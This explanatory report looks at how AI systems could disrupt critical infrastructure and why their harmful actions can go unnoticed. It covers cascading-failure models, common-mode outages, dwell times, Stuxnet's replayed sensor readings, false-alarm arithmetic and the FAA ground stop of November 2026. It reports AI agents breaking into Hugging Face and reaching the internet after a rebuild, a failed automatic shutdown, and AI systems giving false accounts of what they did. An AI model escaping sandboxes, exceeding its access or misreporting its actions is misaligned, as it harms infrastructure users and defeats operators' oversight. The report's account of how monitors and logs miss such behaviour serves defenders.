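These thresholds are not predictions for a real country's power grid. The model assumes that every node depends on exactly one other, that failures are random, and that the networks are extremely large. It includes no batteries or repairs. It also leaves out how electricity flows, including the shift of power onto neighbouring lines that spread the 2003 blackout.

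### Partial dependence and backup power

Real networks depend on each other only partly. A power station might have its own radio link, and a data centre might have a generator. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore changed the model so that only some nodes needed a partner in the other network. The networks still collapsed suddenly when enough nodes needed partners, but when few did, the share of nodes still working declined gradually, even though failures still passed back and forth between the networks.

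In one version, every node in the second network depended on the first, and the collapse was gradual only if fewer than about 21% of the first network's nodes depended on the second. If that applied to a real power grid, its operator could help a lot by giving most sites their own means of control, even if every telephone exchange still needed the grid.

This result is less reassuring for networks whose connections depend on geography. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) modelled networks as square grids of points, each connected only to its neighbours, a little like power lines that link nearby places. Even the slightest dependence between two such networks made the collapse sudden. A single network survived until about 41% of its points had failed, while a fully dependent pair survived only until about 17% had.

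Adding the physics of electricity to a model can reverse the conclusion. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) simulated a 2,383-node grid, based on Poland's, linked to a communication network. They removed 5% of the nodes at random and let the overloads spread. When a line was overloaded, a control centre could collect readings and order changes in supply or demand, but only at places it could still reach.

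Korkali and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, reliable batteries kept the communication equipment working through the power failure. In the second, the equipment was more likely to fail where customers had lost more power. In both, adding connections between the power and communication networks made the grid more robust, because the control centre could stop overloads from spreading. In the third, generators and customers lost power as soon as the local communication equipment failed, and adding connections made the grid weaker. The researchers call this third design unrealistic because engineers try hard to avoid it.

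This simulation is better evidence about power grids than the abstract models because it includes how overloads move. It suggests that a utility's equipment should keep running under local control if its AI system stops. But the simulation assumes that the control centre always chooses the best response. If an AI system chose a bad one, the connections that make the grid more robust would carry the bad command to more places, and batteries wouldn't prevent that.

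### One faulty component in many networks

Two organisations can also fail at the same time without depending on each other, which engineers call a common-mode failure. A bank in Sydney and a hospital in Ohio may have no connection, but an update to software they both use could stop both on the same morning.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent out a faulty update to its software that monitors Windows computers for intruders. The software runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. AI did not cause the failure.

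The outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies, small businesses and government offices, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. A small number of machines could do this much damage because many of them belonged to large organisations that run essential services.

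Sharing a component can make each network fail less often, but it can also make them all fail at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own scheduling system, which fails on 1% of days. On a typical day one hospital's system is down, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 switch to a better shared system that fails on only 0.1% of days, each hospital has a tenth as many failures. But about once every three years all 100 fail together, and no neighbour can help. In the American ransomware attacks, neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, which they could do only because their own computers still worked.

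A shared AI model would create the same problem. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise in the AI supply chain could affect otherwise unconnected organisations. Unlike the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, a faulty model might keep answering, but with slightly worse advice about drug doses in one place and power lines in another.

A shared model can also defeat a backup. If two systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a number called beta, the fraction of each system's failures that affect both:

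chance that both fail = *β* × *f* + ((1 − *β*) × *f*)²

Suppose two AI systems each fail 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures have a cause that affects both. Both would then fail together about 0.11% of the time, about 11 times as often as if their failures were independent. An operator who uses one AI system to check another should therefore find out whether both use the same model. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of failures that AI systems in infrastructure have in common, so this example shows why shared causes matter but can't be used to estimate the risk.

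Operators can reduce the risk by installing an update on a few machines first and waiting before they install it everywhere. That is harder when the model runs in a supplier's data centre and the supplier decides when to change it.

### Agents that pass on errors

AI agents could also pass a mistake from one organisation to another. For example, during a blackout a utility's agent might read an old repair ticket and announce that power will return at 18:00. A hospital's agent might then cancel a delivery of generator fuel, and the fuel company's agent might send the tanker to another customer. At 18:00 the power would still be off and the hospital would be running out of fuel.

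It was not unusual for the hospital's agent to rely on the company that knew most about the power cut, and the message contained no sign that the time was a guess. A human planner could make the same decision, but might telephone the utility before cancelling the fuel. If other agents had repeated the 18:00 estimate, the planner might mistake several copies of one error for independent reports.

Thapa and colleagues describe a similar problem at a hypothetical grid company, where other tools reuse the AI assistant's false or outdated information and delay containment. They point out that shared software and data can link infrastructures in ways that a map of physical connections would not show. For example, a hospital's emergency plan may list its power lines and generators but not the AI agent that reads the utility's messages.

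Such errors may be more likely during a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems struggle with situations that differ from their training data, such as the rare failure of several networks at once. They also call electricity and information technology "escalation hubs" through which an initial AI failure could spread. They support this with reasoning and do not measure how often it happens. In the hospital example, independent checks such as a fuel gauge or a call to the control room could stop the error before it did harm.

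### Experts' estimates of catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

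On average, the specialists estimated a 21.0% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks if organisations and governments added no new protections, and a 21.5% chance from dangerous AI capabilities, which include hacking and deception. With practical, cost-effective protections, both estimates fell to 12%. They judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors across the risks.

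The 21% figure is not the chance that AI will bring down critical infrastructure, because the weapons category also covers biological and nuclear weapons, and infrastructure damage was only one of ten kinds of harm the specialists considered. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are very different events. The financial threshold is about 18 times Parametrix's estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

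The study reports what specialists believe, without data on how often their predictions come true. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not proven forecasters and that people worried about AI may have been keener to take part. Other research has found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than successful forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, although for much worse disasters, such as 800 million deaths. The survey also ended before the incidents of 2026, which could have changed people's minds.

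Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, has forecast that misconfigured AI will shut down a major country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Misconfiguration could plausibly cause a shutdown, since Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for the much smaller interruption involving its Kiro agent. The forecast's likelihood depends on what counts as a shutdown, since losing one control centre for an hour is much more likely than losing a national grid for a day.

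### Could AI agents take over the internet?

Franzen (2026) reported on 12 September, in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called for the AI industry to slow down. Amodei had already argued in an essay that advanced models could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. He now worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

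Amodei's main example was the attack on Hugging Face. That incident is evidence of how agents cooperate to break into one company's systems, but applying it to the entire internet is an extrapolation. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that the agents' safety classifiers were off and that Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would happen.

Several security specialists doubt that failure in one network could bring down others. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Axios that the internet consists of too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover, and that trying would be very expensive. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed the Hugging Face attack on lax sandboxes and the agents' rewards,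 but that explanation is little evidence of what more capable agents could do after escaping.

The need for computing power is a stronger objection. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that the most capable models need huge data centres, so they could not simply copy themselves from one hijacked computer to the next. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that ordinary botnets cost little to run, while an AI swarm needs a model and somewhere to run it. If a company supplies the model, it can cut the attacker off. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids that risk but still has to pay for computing power.

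However, the model does not have to run on every hijacked computer. Attackers could use it to write ordinary malware that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did in 2017 without AI. According to Sabin, researchers at the company Calif have already used AI to help build a program that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, suggests that an agent could rent computers from a cloud company or hack into them, and that its developer would then be unable to switch it off.

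Cost may not be much protection either. Snorre Fagerland estimated that each successful break-in in the Cairn campaign cost $50. At that rate, a million break-ins would cost $50 million, which a government could afford. But the agents in that campaign mostly attacked online shops. Better-defended targets would cost more to break into, and some owners of the million hacked sites would respond while the attack was still under way.

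A takeover of the entire internet within a year looks unlikely on this evidence, but an attacker could cause a disaster without one. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, a company that sells protection against online attacks, told Axios that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. The CrowdStrike outage supports his claim, since one company's mistake affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers but disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. However, nobody has shown that agents can take over such a supplier and use its updates to spread. This danger is more specific than the one Amodei described, and the suppliers themselves could test for it.

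## Why might nobody notice?

An AI system's harmful action can go unnoticed because nobody knows the system is there, its account is legitimate, the equipment keeps few records, or the damage looks like an ordinary fault. Monitoring software may raise an alarm, but staff may misread it or have thousands of other alarms to check. Human intruders have stayed hidden for months or years for the same reasons, and there is much more evidence about them than about AI agents.

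### How long human intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being discovered. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports the median every year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

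The IT workers are a useful comparison for an AI agent that an organisation installs itself. The employer gives the worker an account and expects it to be used every day, so any harmful activity is mixed in with ordinary work.

The overall median probably understates how long intruders go unnoticed, because it covers only break-ins that somebody eventually discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that attackers announced themselves in 14% of cases, as ransomware criminals often do, and that another 34% of victims heard from some other outsider. The figures are also a poor guide to AI intruders, because Mandiant does not think AI directly caused the breaches of 2025.

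In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, US agencies report that the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' IT systems for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The hackers did very little once they had access, which is one reason the agencies think they were preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis.

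SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* describes one victim, Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. According to CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network*, the hackers had entered by February 2023, and the utility found out in November, when the FBI alerted it.

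Large organisations with specialist security staff have missed intruders too. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps customers monitor their networks. The US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) dates the start of the campaign to September 2019. The agency's *Cybersecurity* (2022) gives January 2019, a date that came from SolarWinds' chief executive.

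The attackers put malicious code into Orion on 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds unknowingly distributed it in updates between March and June, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. Nearly 18,000 customers received it. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November and told SolarWinds about the malicious code on 12 December. That was almost ten months after the attackers inserted the code, and 15 to 23 months after they first entered SolarWinds' systems, depending on which date of entry is right.

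### No list of AI systems

An organisation cannot check the actions of an AI system it does not know about, and some organisations have limited knowledge even of their ordinary equipment. Littleton, a small utility, had limited visibility into its operational technology (OT) network before it installed monitoring software from Dragos. One of its engineers later told Dragos that seeing which devices should and shouldn't be communicating was "huge". Dragos published this account to promote its product, but a small utility with few specialist staff could easily have had this problem.

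AI systems are harder to list than devices because they can arrive without new equipment, for example in a supplier's update. A list made at installation would therefore soon be wrong. ASD's ACSC advises operators to keep a registry of agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running.

Shadow AI is often missing from the logs as well as the list, according to Thapa and colleagues. This makes later investigation harder. If engineers do not know that their scheduling software contains an agent, they will probably look for a human mistake or an ordinary software bug.

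### Ordinary-looking actions under valid accounts

Many security tools look for malicious software, so they are less useful against an intruder who logs in with a real employee's password and uses programs already on the computer, as the hacking group Volt Typhoon did. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the research organisation MITRE, says in *Dark Reading* that the group's avoidance of custom tools affects how defenders have to look for it.

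An AI agent that the organisation installed has its own account, so it doesn't need to steal a password. If the hypothetical grid company's maintenance assistant booked a power line and its backup for repair on the same morning, the log would show only permitted changes by the correct account. Someone reading the log would recognise the danger only if they knew how the two lines depend on each other, and that information may be in a different system.

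Some monitoring tools compare an account's activity with its past behaviour. They work well for a payroll clerk who suddenly starts opening engineering files, but less well for an agent whose tasks change every day. They also work less well for an agent that has behaved wrongly since it was installed, because the tool treats that behaviour as normal. ASD's ACSC adds that these tools may not expose somebody impersonating an agent until something clearly abnormal happens.

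### Missing records

Old industrial controllers often keep minimal logs. An investigator may be able to tell from a pressure reading elsewhere that a valve closed at 03:12, but not which account sent the command.

Some newer equipment has the same weakness. Routers and other network devices often have little storage and cannot run standard security software. Attackers have used such devices to hide BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them remote access. Mandiant reports that intruders in BRICKSTORM cases went undetected for an average of 393 days, but organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days. By the time such a victim discovers the intruder, it has lost the records of the first 303 days and may never learn how the intruder got in.

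Investigators of the SolarWinds campaign had a similar problem at US government agencies. GAO reports that the evidence was limited partly because some agencies had preserved much less data than others.

Dragos says IT and OT traffic had been running on the same network at Littleton, and its staff found the hackers' activity close to the utility's OT. According to the account that MITRE summarises, however, separation between parts of the network kept the hackers out of the OT. Both can be true if the separation was partial. But a utility that can't see much of its OT traffic would struggle to rule out an intrusion there.

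### Stuxnet and the normal readings

An operator's screen shows what software reports, which may differ from what the machine is doing. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm software failed without warning, so its operators received no alarms as power lines failed. The Stuxnet malware created such a mismatch deliberately, showing operators normal readings while it sabotaged centrifuges.

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control system had no internet connection, and the attackers supposedly got the program inside on a contractor's USB stick, according to Communications of the ACM. Stuxnet's designers therefore could not direct each step from outside. The program monitored the equipment and began the attack by itself when particular conditions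 were met. While it interfered with the machines, it showed the operators pressure, temperature and other readings that it had recorded during normal operation.

An earlier version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) explains that this version closed valves in six of the 18 cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges, in one section of the plant. It could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. The security company Symantec worked this out only in early 2013.

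Stuxnet is strong evidence that a program can cause physical damage in an isolated plant for a long time without anybody directing it or the staff recognising it, although it was not AI and its programmers had decided in advance what it would do. Ralph Langner, a German security consultant who analysed the malware, argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) that people who responded by emphasising isolation, antivirus software and security updates had misunderstood how the attack worked.

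### Damage that looks like a routine fault

The operators at Natanz also had an innocent explanation for broken centrifuges, because the model they used broke often. Failure rates could reach 10% a year, according to officials quoted in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security. At that rate, a section of the plant with 2,952 centrifuges would lose about 295 a year, or nearly six a week, without any sabotage. Chance alone would typically move the weekly count up or down by two or three.

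Later damage was too large to be routine. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, a major problem affected at least 11 cascades in one section, and Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. The staff must have noticed that many broken machines, but while the readings looked normal, they could reasonably have blamed a design fault or poor manufacturing.

People could blame damage caused by an AI system on something else. If a transformer fails months after an AI agent postponed its inspection, engineers may blame its age. Age probably did contribute, so the explanation would seem complete and nobody would have a reason to check who had changed the inspection dates. Asking the agent might not settle the matter either. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) warns that AI systems can give false information about what they did and why.

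### Alarms that staff see but do not understand

In *Why Was the SolarWinds Campaign So Difficult to Detect* (2021), Breaking Defense asked why only one of tens of thousands of victims had found the intrusion. It later emerged that the US Justice Department had seen signs of it six months before FireEye did. In late May 2020 the department noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet.

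The department asked SolarWinds about the traffic it had detected. Techzine reports that the company looked for a vulnerability in its software and found none. The department then signed a contract with SolarWinds. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), drawing on reporting by Wired, says the department didn't realise what it had detected "and so ignored it", which is a little unfair because the department did ask the company about it.

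The investigators had noticed the right server and contacted the right company, but they could not tell from one server that thousands of other customers had the same malicious code. The attackers had been in victims' networks for four to nine months by the time Mandiant, then part of FireEye, exposed the campaign, according to Slashdot's *The DOJ Detected the SolarWinds Hack 6 Months Earlier Than First Disclosed*.

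OpenAI's staff made a similar misjudgement in June 2026, when they investigated an alert about their agents and let the test continue. In both cases the alert was real and somebody looked into it, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped much. The staff did not know how far the problem extended.

An alert can also seem too minor to deserve attention. Often one criminal group breaks into a network and passes its access to another, which carries out the serious attack. In 2022, the median time between the break-in and this transfer was more than eight hours. By 2025 it had fallen to 22 seconds, according to Kutscher, who therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. The advice is sensible, but an organisation that receives ten thousand alerts a day would find it hard to follow.

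### Why most alarms are false

When harmful actions are very rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a large network logs 10 million actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any others:

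- True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alarms: 9,999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 19 ÷ 10,019 ≈ 0.19%, or about one in 530

A detector that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless actions would therefore still be wrong in 99.8% of its alarms. An analyst who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right just as often, but would miss every harmful action.

The table compares this detector with one that has a tenth of its false alarm rate. It assumes that checking an alarm takes five minutes and that analysts work eight-hour shifts without breaks.

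| | False alarm rate of 0.1% | False alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per day | 19 | 19 |
| False alarms per day | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 530 | About 1 in 54 |
| Analysts needed each day | About 104 | About 11 |

The improvement makes the work possible for a large bank, though probably not for a rural hospital. Most of the alarms would still be false. For half of them to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 526,000. Catching more of the harmful actions would help much less. If a detector caught all 20 but kept the original false alarm rate, only about one in 500 of its alarms would be real.

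The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every action separately. If one agent takes all 20 harmful actions, its account may produce 19 alarms in a day. If 10,000 false alarms were spread evenly over 5,000 accounts, each account would have two, so 19 would stand out. Mandiant recommends the general approach of connecting related events instead of reviewing each alert alone. But false alarms also cluster in real networks. An unusual but harmless backup program might set off hundreds every night.

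### Are AI agents easier to notice than people?

An AI agent that breaks in from outside is probably easier to notice than a skilled human spy, at least for now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left thousands of log entries, and the company found the break-in within about five days, well under Mandiant's median of 14 days. Volt Typhoon's hackers left much less evidence because they did almost nothing for long periods. The agents in the 2026 cases were mostly trying to finish a task, which takes a lot of activity, and they did not need to stay in the network for years to do it.

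Heavy activity makes an AI easier to detect only if somebody is watching. Outside researchers reported the thousands of posts on the German wiki, and the agency that runs the Australian Medicare portal learned only from OpenAI that the portal had been broken into.

ASD's ACSC warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds completes 8,640 in a day. A reviewer who spends a minute on each would need 18 eight-hour shifts to check that one day's work, and organisations can run hundreds of agents in parallel. Other software can do a first check, but that brings back the problem of false alarms.

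An agent that the organisation installed itself is likely to be harder to notice than an intruding one. Its account normally performs thousands of actions a day, so a high count wouldn't raise suspicion. ASD's ACSC notes that agents' logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured. When several agents share a task, each may hold only a fragment of the record. An investigator may have far more data than a human employee would have left and still struggle to work out which decision caused the harm.

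A fair comparison of how quickly defenders notice people and agents would give both the same task on the same network. The incidents of 2026 are a poor substitute because they include only agents that somebody caught, which probably makes agents look easier to detect than they are.

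## Why is unnoticed action worse than a visible failure?

When staff do not notice a harmful action, it can continue longer, and they may repair the wrong thing. They cannot be sure they have removed the cause, and they learn nothing from what happened. How serious these problems are depends on the circumstances. A large visible failure can do more damage than a small unnoticed one, so the fair comparison is between the same action noticed and unnoticed.

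### How delay adds to harm

The total harm is the rate of harm added up from the first harmful action until somebody stops it:

total harm = ∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*, where *T* = dwell time + containment time

Here *h*(*t*) is the harm per hour at time *t*, and containment time runs from discovery until the harm stops. For an agent that the organisation itself installed, timing starts at the agent's first harmful action.

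If an AI system causes harm at a constant rate, the total harm is the rate multiplied by the time before someone stops it. A system that causes three extra complications per 1,000 operations, in a hospital that performs 10,000 a year, causes 30 in one year and 60 in two.

Delay matters much more when the rate of harm grows. Suppose an intruding agent starts with one foothold, meaning a computer or account it controls, and the number of footholds doubles every six hours. It has 16 after one day and 4,096 after three. If every foothold does the same harm per hour, the total harm after three days is 273 times the total after one. Stopping the agent six hours sooner would halve the three-day total, whereas at a constant rate of harm it would prevent only 8%.

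A slow response after discovery is just as harmful. In September 2026 OpenAI's engineers took about two and a half hours to stop a training run after its automatic shutdown failed. At the rate in this example, the number of footholds would grow by a third in that time.

The six-hour doubling time is an illustration. Real spread has limits, because the agent may run out of vulnerable machines or money, or encounter better-defended systems. If it could reach only 500 machines, the doubling would end after about 54 hours, and harm would then build up at a constant rate. Some harm is also complete almost at once. If an intruder has already copied a hospital's records, discovering the theft three days sooner would not make them private again.

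Other harm occurs only when something triggers it. A badly set protective relay, for example, may cause no harm until a fault occurs on the grid. If such faults happen at random, once a year on average, the chance that one occurs within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*T*), which is about 4% in two weeks and 39% in six months.

Microsoft had an unnoticed defect in its network servers, though AI did not cause it. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the company introduced the defect in July 2026 and did not detect it until 12 November. That day, a routine switchover sent more traffic through the servers while about 14% of their capacity was already unavailable. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were not responding, and full recovery took over 24 hours.

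### How much time each network allows

| Network | Harm that develops quickly | Harm that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Runaway trading: Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of trading | A changed account number: days or weeks, until a supplier misses a payment |
| Power | Lost lines: about an hour from the first major line failure to an unstoppable cascade in 2003 | A wrong relay setting: months, until a fault or high demand |
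| Hospital | Lost computers: minutes matter for strokes and cardiac arrests | A small rise in complications: nearly two years to detect in the surgical example |
| Military | A false warning of attack: minutes | A misread intrusion: hours or days in a crisis, longer in peacetime |

Most detection delays in the 2026 incidents were far too long to prevent the quick harms in this table. Hugging Face took up to five days to notice its intruder, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. But runaway trades and blackouts are obvious once they start, so better detection would help most before then, for example by finding a wrong setting or an unnecessary permission. In a hospital, detecting a slow harm after it has started can still prevent most of it.

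### The air traffic stoppage of 13 November 2026

Even when a failure is visible, its cause may be unclear. Attribution means establishing which system acted, who ran it and whether the action was intended. If people get this wrong, they may repair a healthy component, blame an innocent company or government, or go on trusting false data. A failure in US air traffic control was hard to attribute even with several government agencies working on it.

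At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at control centres across the country. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, ordered a ground stop at 3:54 p.m., according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). The order kept aircraft from taking off. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers and pilots landed them safely using the systems that still worked, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

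The FAA's telecommunications network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its older equipment could handle. MeriTalk reports that the overload affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA identified two likely sources, in El Dorado, Arkansas, and Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had replaced equipment at Amarillo about three weeks earlier and was working at El Dorado that day. L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

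People suspected AI partly because of the timing. Three days earlier, the FAA had extended an AI tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres. SMART uses weather, schedules and other data to recommend changes to air traffic, and people decide whether to make them, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system, officials say no link to ground stop* (2026). When a reporter asked about the tool, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said, "We're looking at that", according to Tangermann's *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (2026). SMART's maker denied any connection.

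Later that day Mullin said there was no sign so far of a cyberattack or rogue AI, but that nothing was certain. On 14 November FAA head Bryan Bedford reported "zero evidence of anything nefarious and zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to The Tribune's *Don't believe so*. He did not yet know whether the installation, the settings or the router itself had caused the problem.

On 15 November, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy still had not completely ruled out a cyberattack (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have hit the FAA*). The next day, Mullin said an expert had blamed AI for the recent run of technology failures, which had also affected Microsoft and banks (Carter, 2026, *Mullin says expert blamed AI for outages as Duffy calls situation 'head-scratcher'*).

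More than two weeks after the failure, the parties gave somewhat different explanations:

- On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable.
- On 1 December Bedford told Congress that a technician had tried to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and failed. He returned on 13 November, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault that prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words, and a backup copper line carried the resulting flood of messages into the network. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* gives this account, which is preliminary.
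- On 2 December Duffy said L3Harris had configured and placed the router in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. He said the router itself was sound, and asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router manufacturer, had also said its devices "did not fail". Each company's explanation protects its own reputation. Duffy also has a reason to emphasise the contractor's mistakes over the FAA's, although he admitted that the agency should have supervised L3Harris better. None of these explanations involves AI.

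### What records could rule out an AI system?

Rediff's *FAA Outage* (2026) quotes Mullin giving three reasons for doubting that there had been a cyberattack: nobody had claimed responsibility, there was no "chatter", and investigators had found no "footprints" in the system. The first two are poor evidence on whether an AI agent has strayed into a network by accident. Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI did not know its agents had carried it out. The lack of footprints is better evidence, but only if the network keeps logs that would show them.

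Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had still not handed over the network logs from 13 November. L3Harris said it had given the FAA full access and that officials began reviewing the logs on 14 November. If Duffy is right, officials rejected an AI cause without those logs, while by L3Harris's account Bedford made his statement on the day the review began.

He was probably correct anyway. Investigators had found two likely sources of the traffic and knew that a technician had been working at one of them. The network also became stable after L3Harris blocked both sites. A specific mechanical explanation is much better evidence against AI involvement than silence from possible attackers. However, finding the devices that sent the traffic does not explain why they sent it. To rule out an AI system as the reason, investigators would need:

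- a list of the AI systems that could change the routers' settings, and of any AI tools the contractor's staff used for the work;
- a history of those settings that identifies the account behind each change;
- network logs that start before the first installation attempt on 21 October;
- a laboratory test in which the same equipment and settings produce the same flood without an AI system.

Without such records, an official can truthfully report no evidence of AI, even though AI may have been the cause.

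### Removing a system that nobody has identified

Identifying the likely sources also let the FAA protect the rest of the network by turning off the same broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. An organisation that does not know which AI system acted, or which accounts it used, cannot work out what else needs similar protection.

Suppose an agent has left 20 hidden footholds, and a search has a 95% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the search finds all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Even with a 99% chance for each, it misses at least one foothold 18% of the time. The searchers also do not know how many footholds there are, so they may find 18 and think they have finished.

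A victim may therefore have to rebuild every computer the agent could have reached, using software from before the agent arrived. A power company might have to schedule outages to reload its controllers. Rebuilding may not be enough if the cause lies outside the rebuilt computers. OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July and resumed its tests, but the agents reached the internet again within two days.

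An organisation does not always have to rebuild its whole network, though. If an AI model runs in a supplier's data centre, there may be nothing to delete locally, and the operator can cut it off by cancelling its account and keys. Staff could then use good logs to find and reverse the changes it made. If the logs are missing, every record the agent could have altered is suspect, including those in backups made since it arrived.

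### Near misses that nobody sees

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. If somebody notices it, the organisation can correct the underlying flaw before serious harm occurs.

Suppose a flaw causes a series of incidents, each with a probability *d* of becoming a disaster. Staff notice each harmless incident with probability *q* and then fix the flaw. The chance that a disaster happens before they do is:

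*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *q*)

If *d* is 2% and staff notice half of the harmless incidents, the chance of a disaster is about 4%. If they notice only one in 20, the chance rises to about 29%, even though the flaw is no more dangerous.

A visible failure is better only if people act on it, and they may not. The failed installation on 21 October was a warning, but the technician returned three weeks later without knowing about the faulty line. The visible failure did lead to changes. The FAA paused installations of the new routers and said it would reconsider doing such work during the day, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. Bedford told Congress, "We learned about a vulnerability in the system", Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports.

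### Objections

Visible failures also kill people. Hospital staff usually know at once when ransomware has locked their computers, yet the study of US Medicare patients found that deaths rose by about a third among patients already in hospital when an attack began. Knowing about a failure helps only if staff can act on it, so better detection does not replace working backups.

Most unnoticed actions are probably harmless, such as renaming a file or reading a page the agent does not need. Most of the tens of thousands of incidents that AI developers were reviewing in September are not known to have caused harm. Investigating every odd action would take staff time that a hospital or utility needs for other work, so it makes sense to concentrate on systems where one wrong action could injure someone or be hard to reverse. There is still a case for keeping records of the rest, because a harmless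 action may reveal a permission that could later allow damage.

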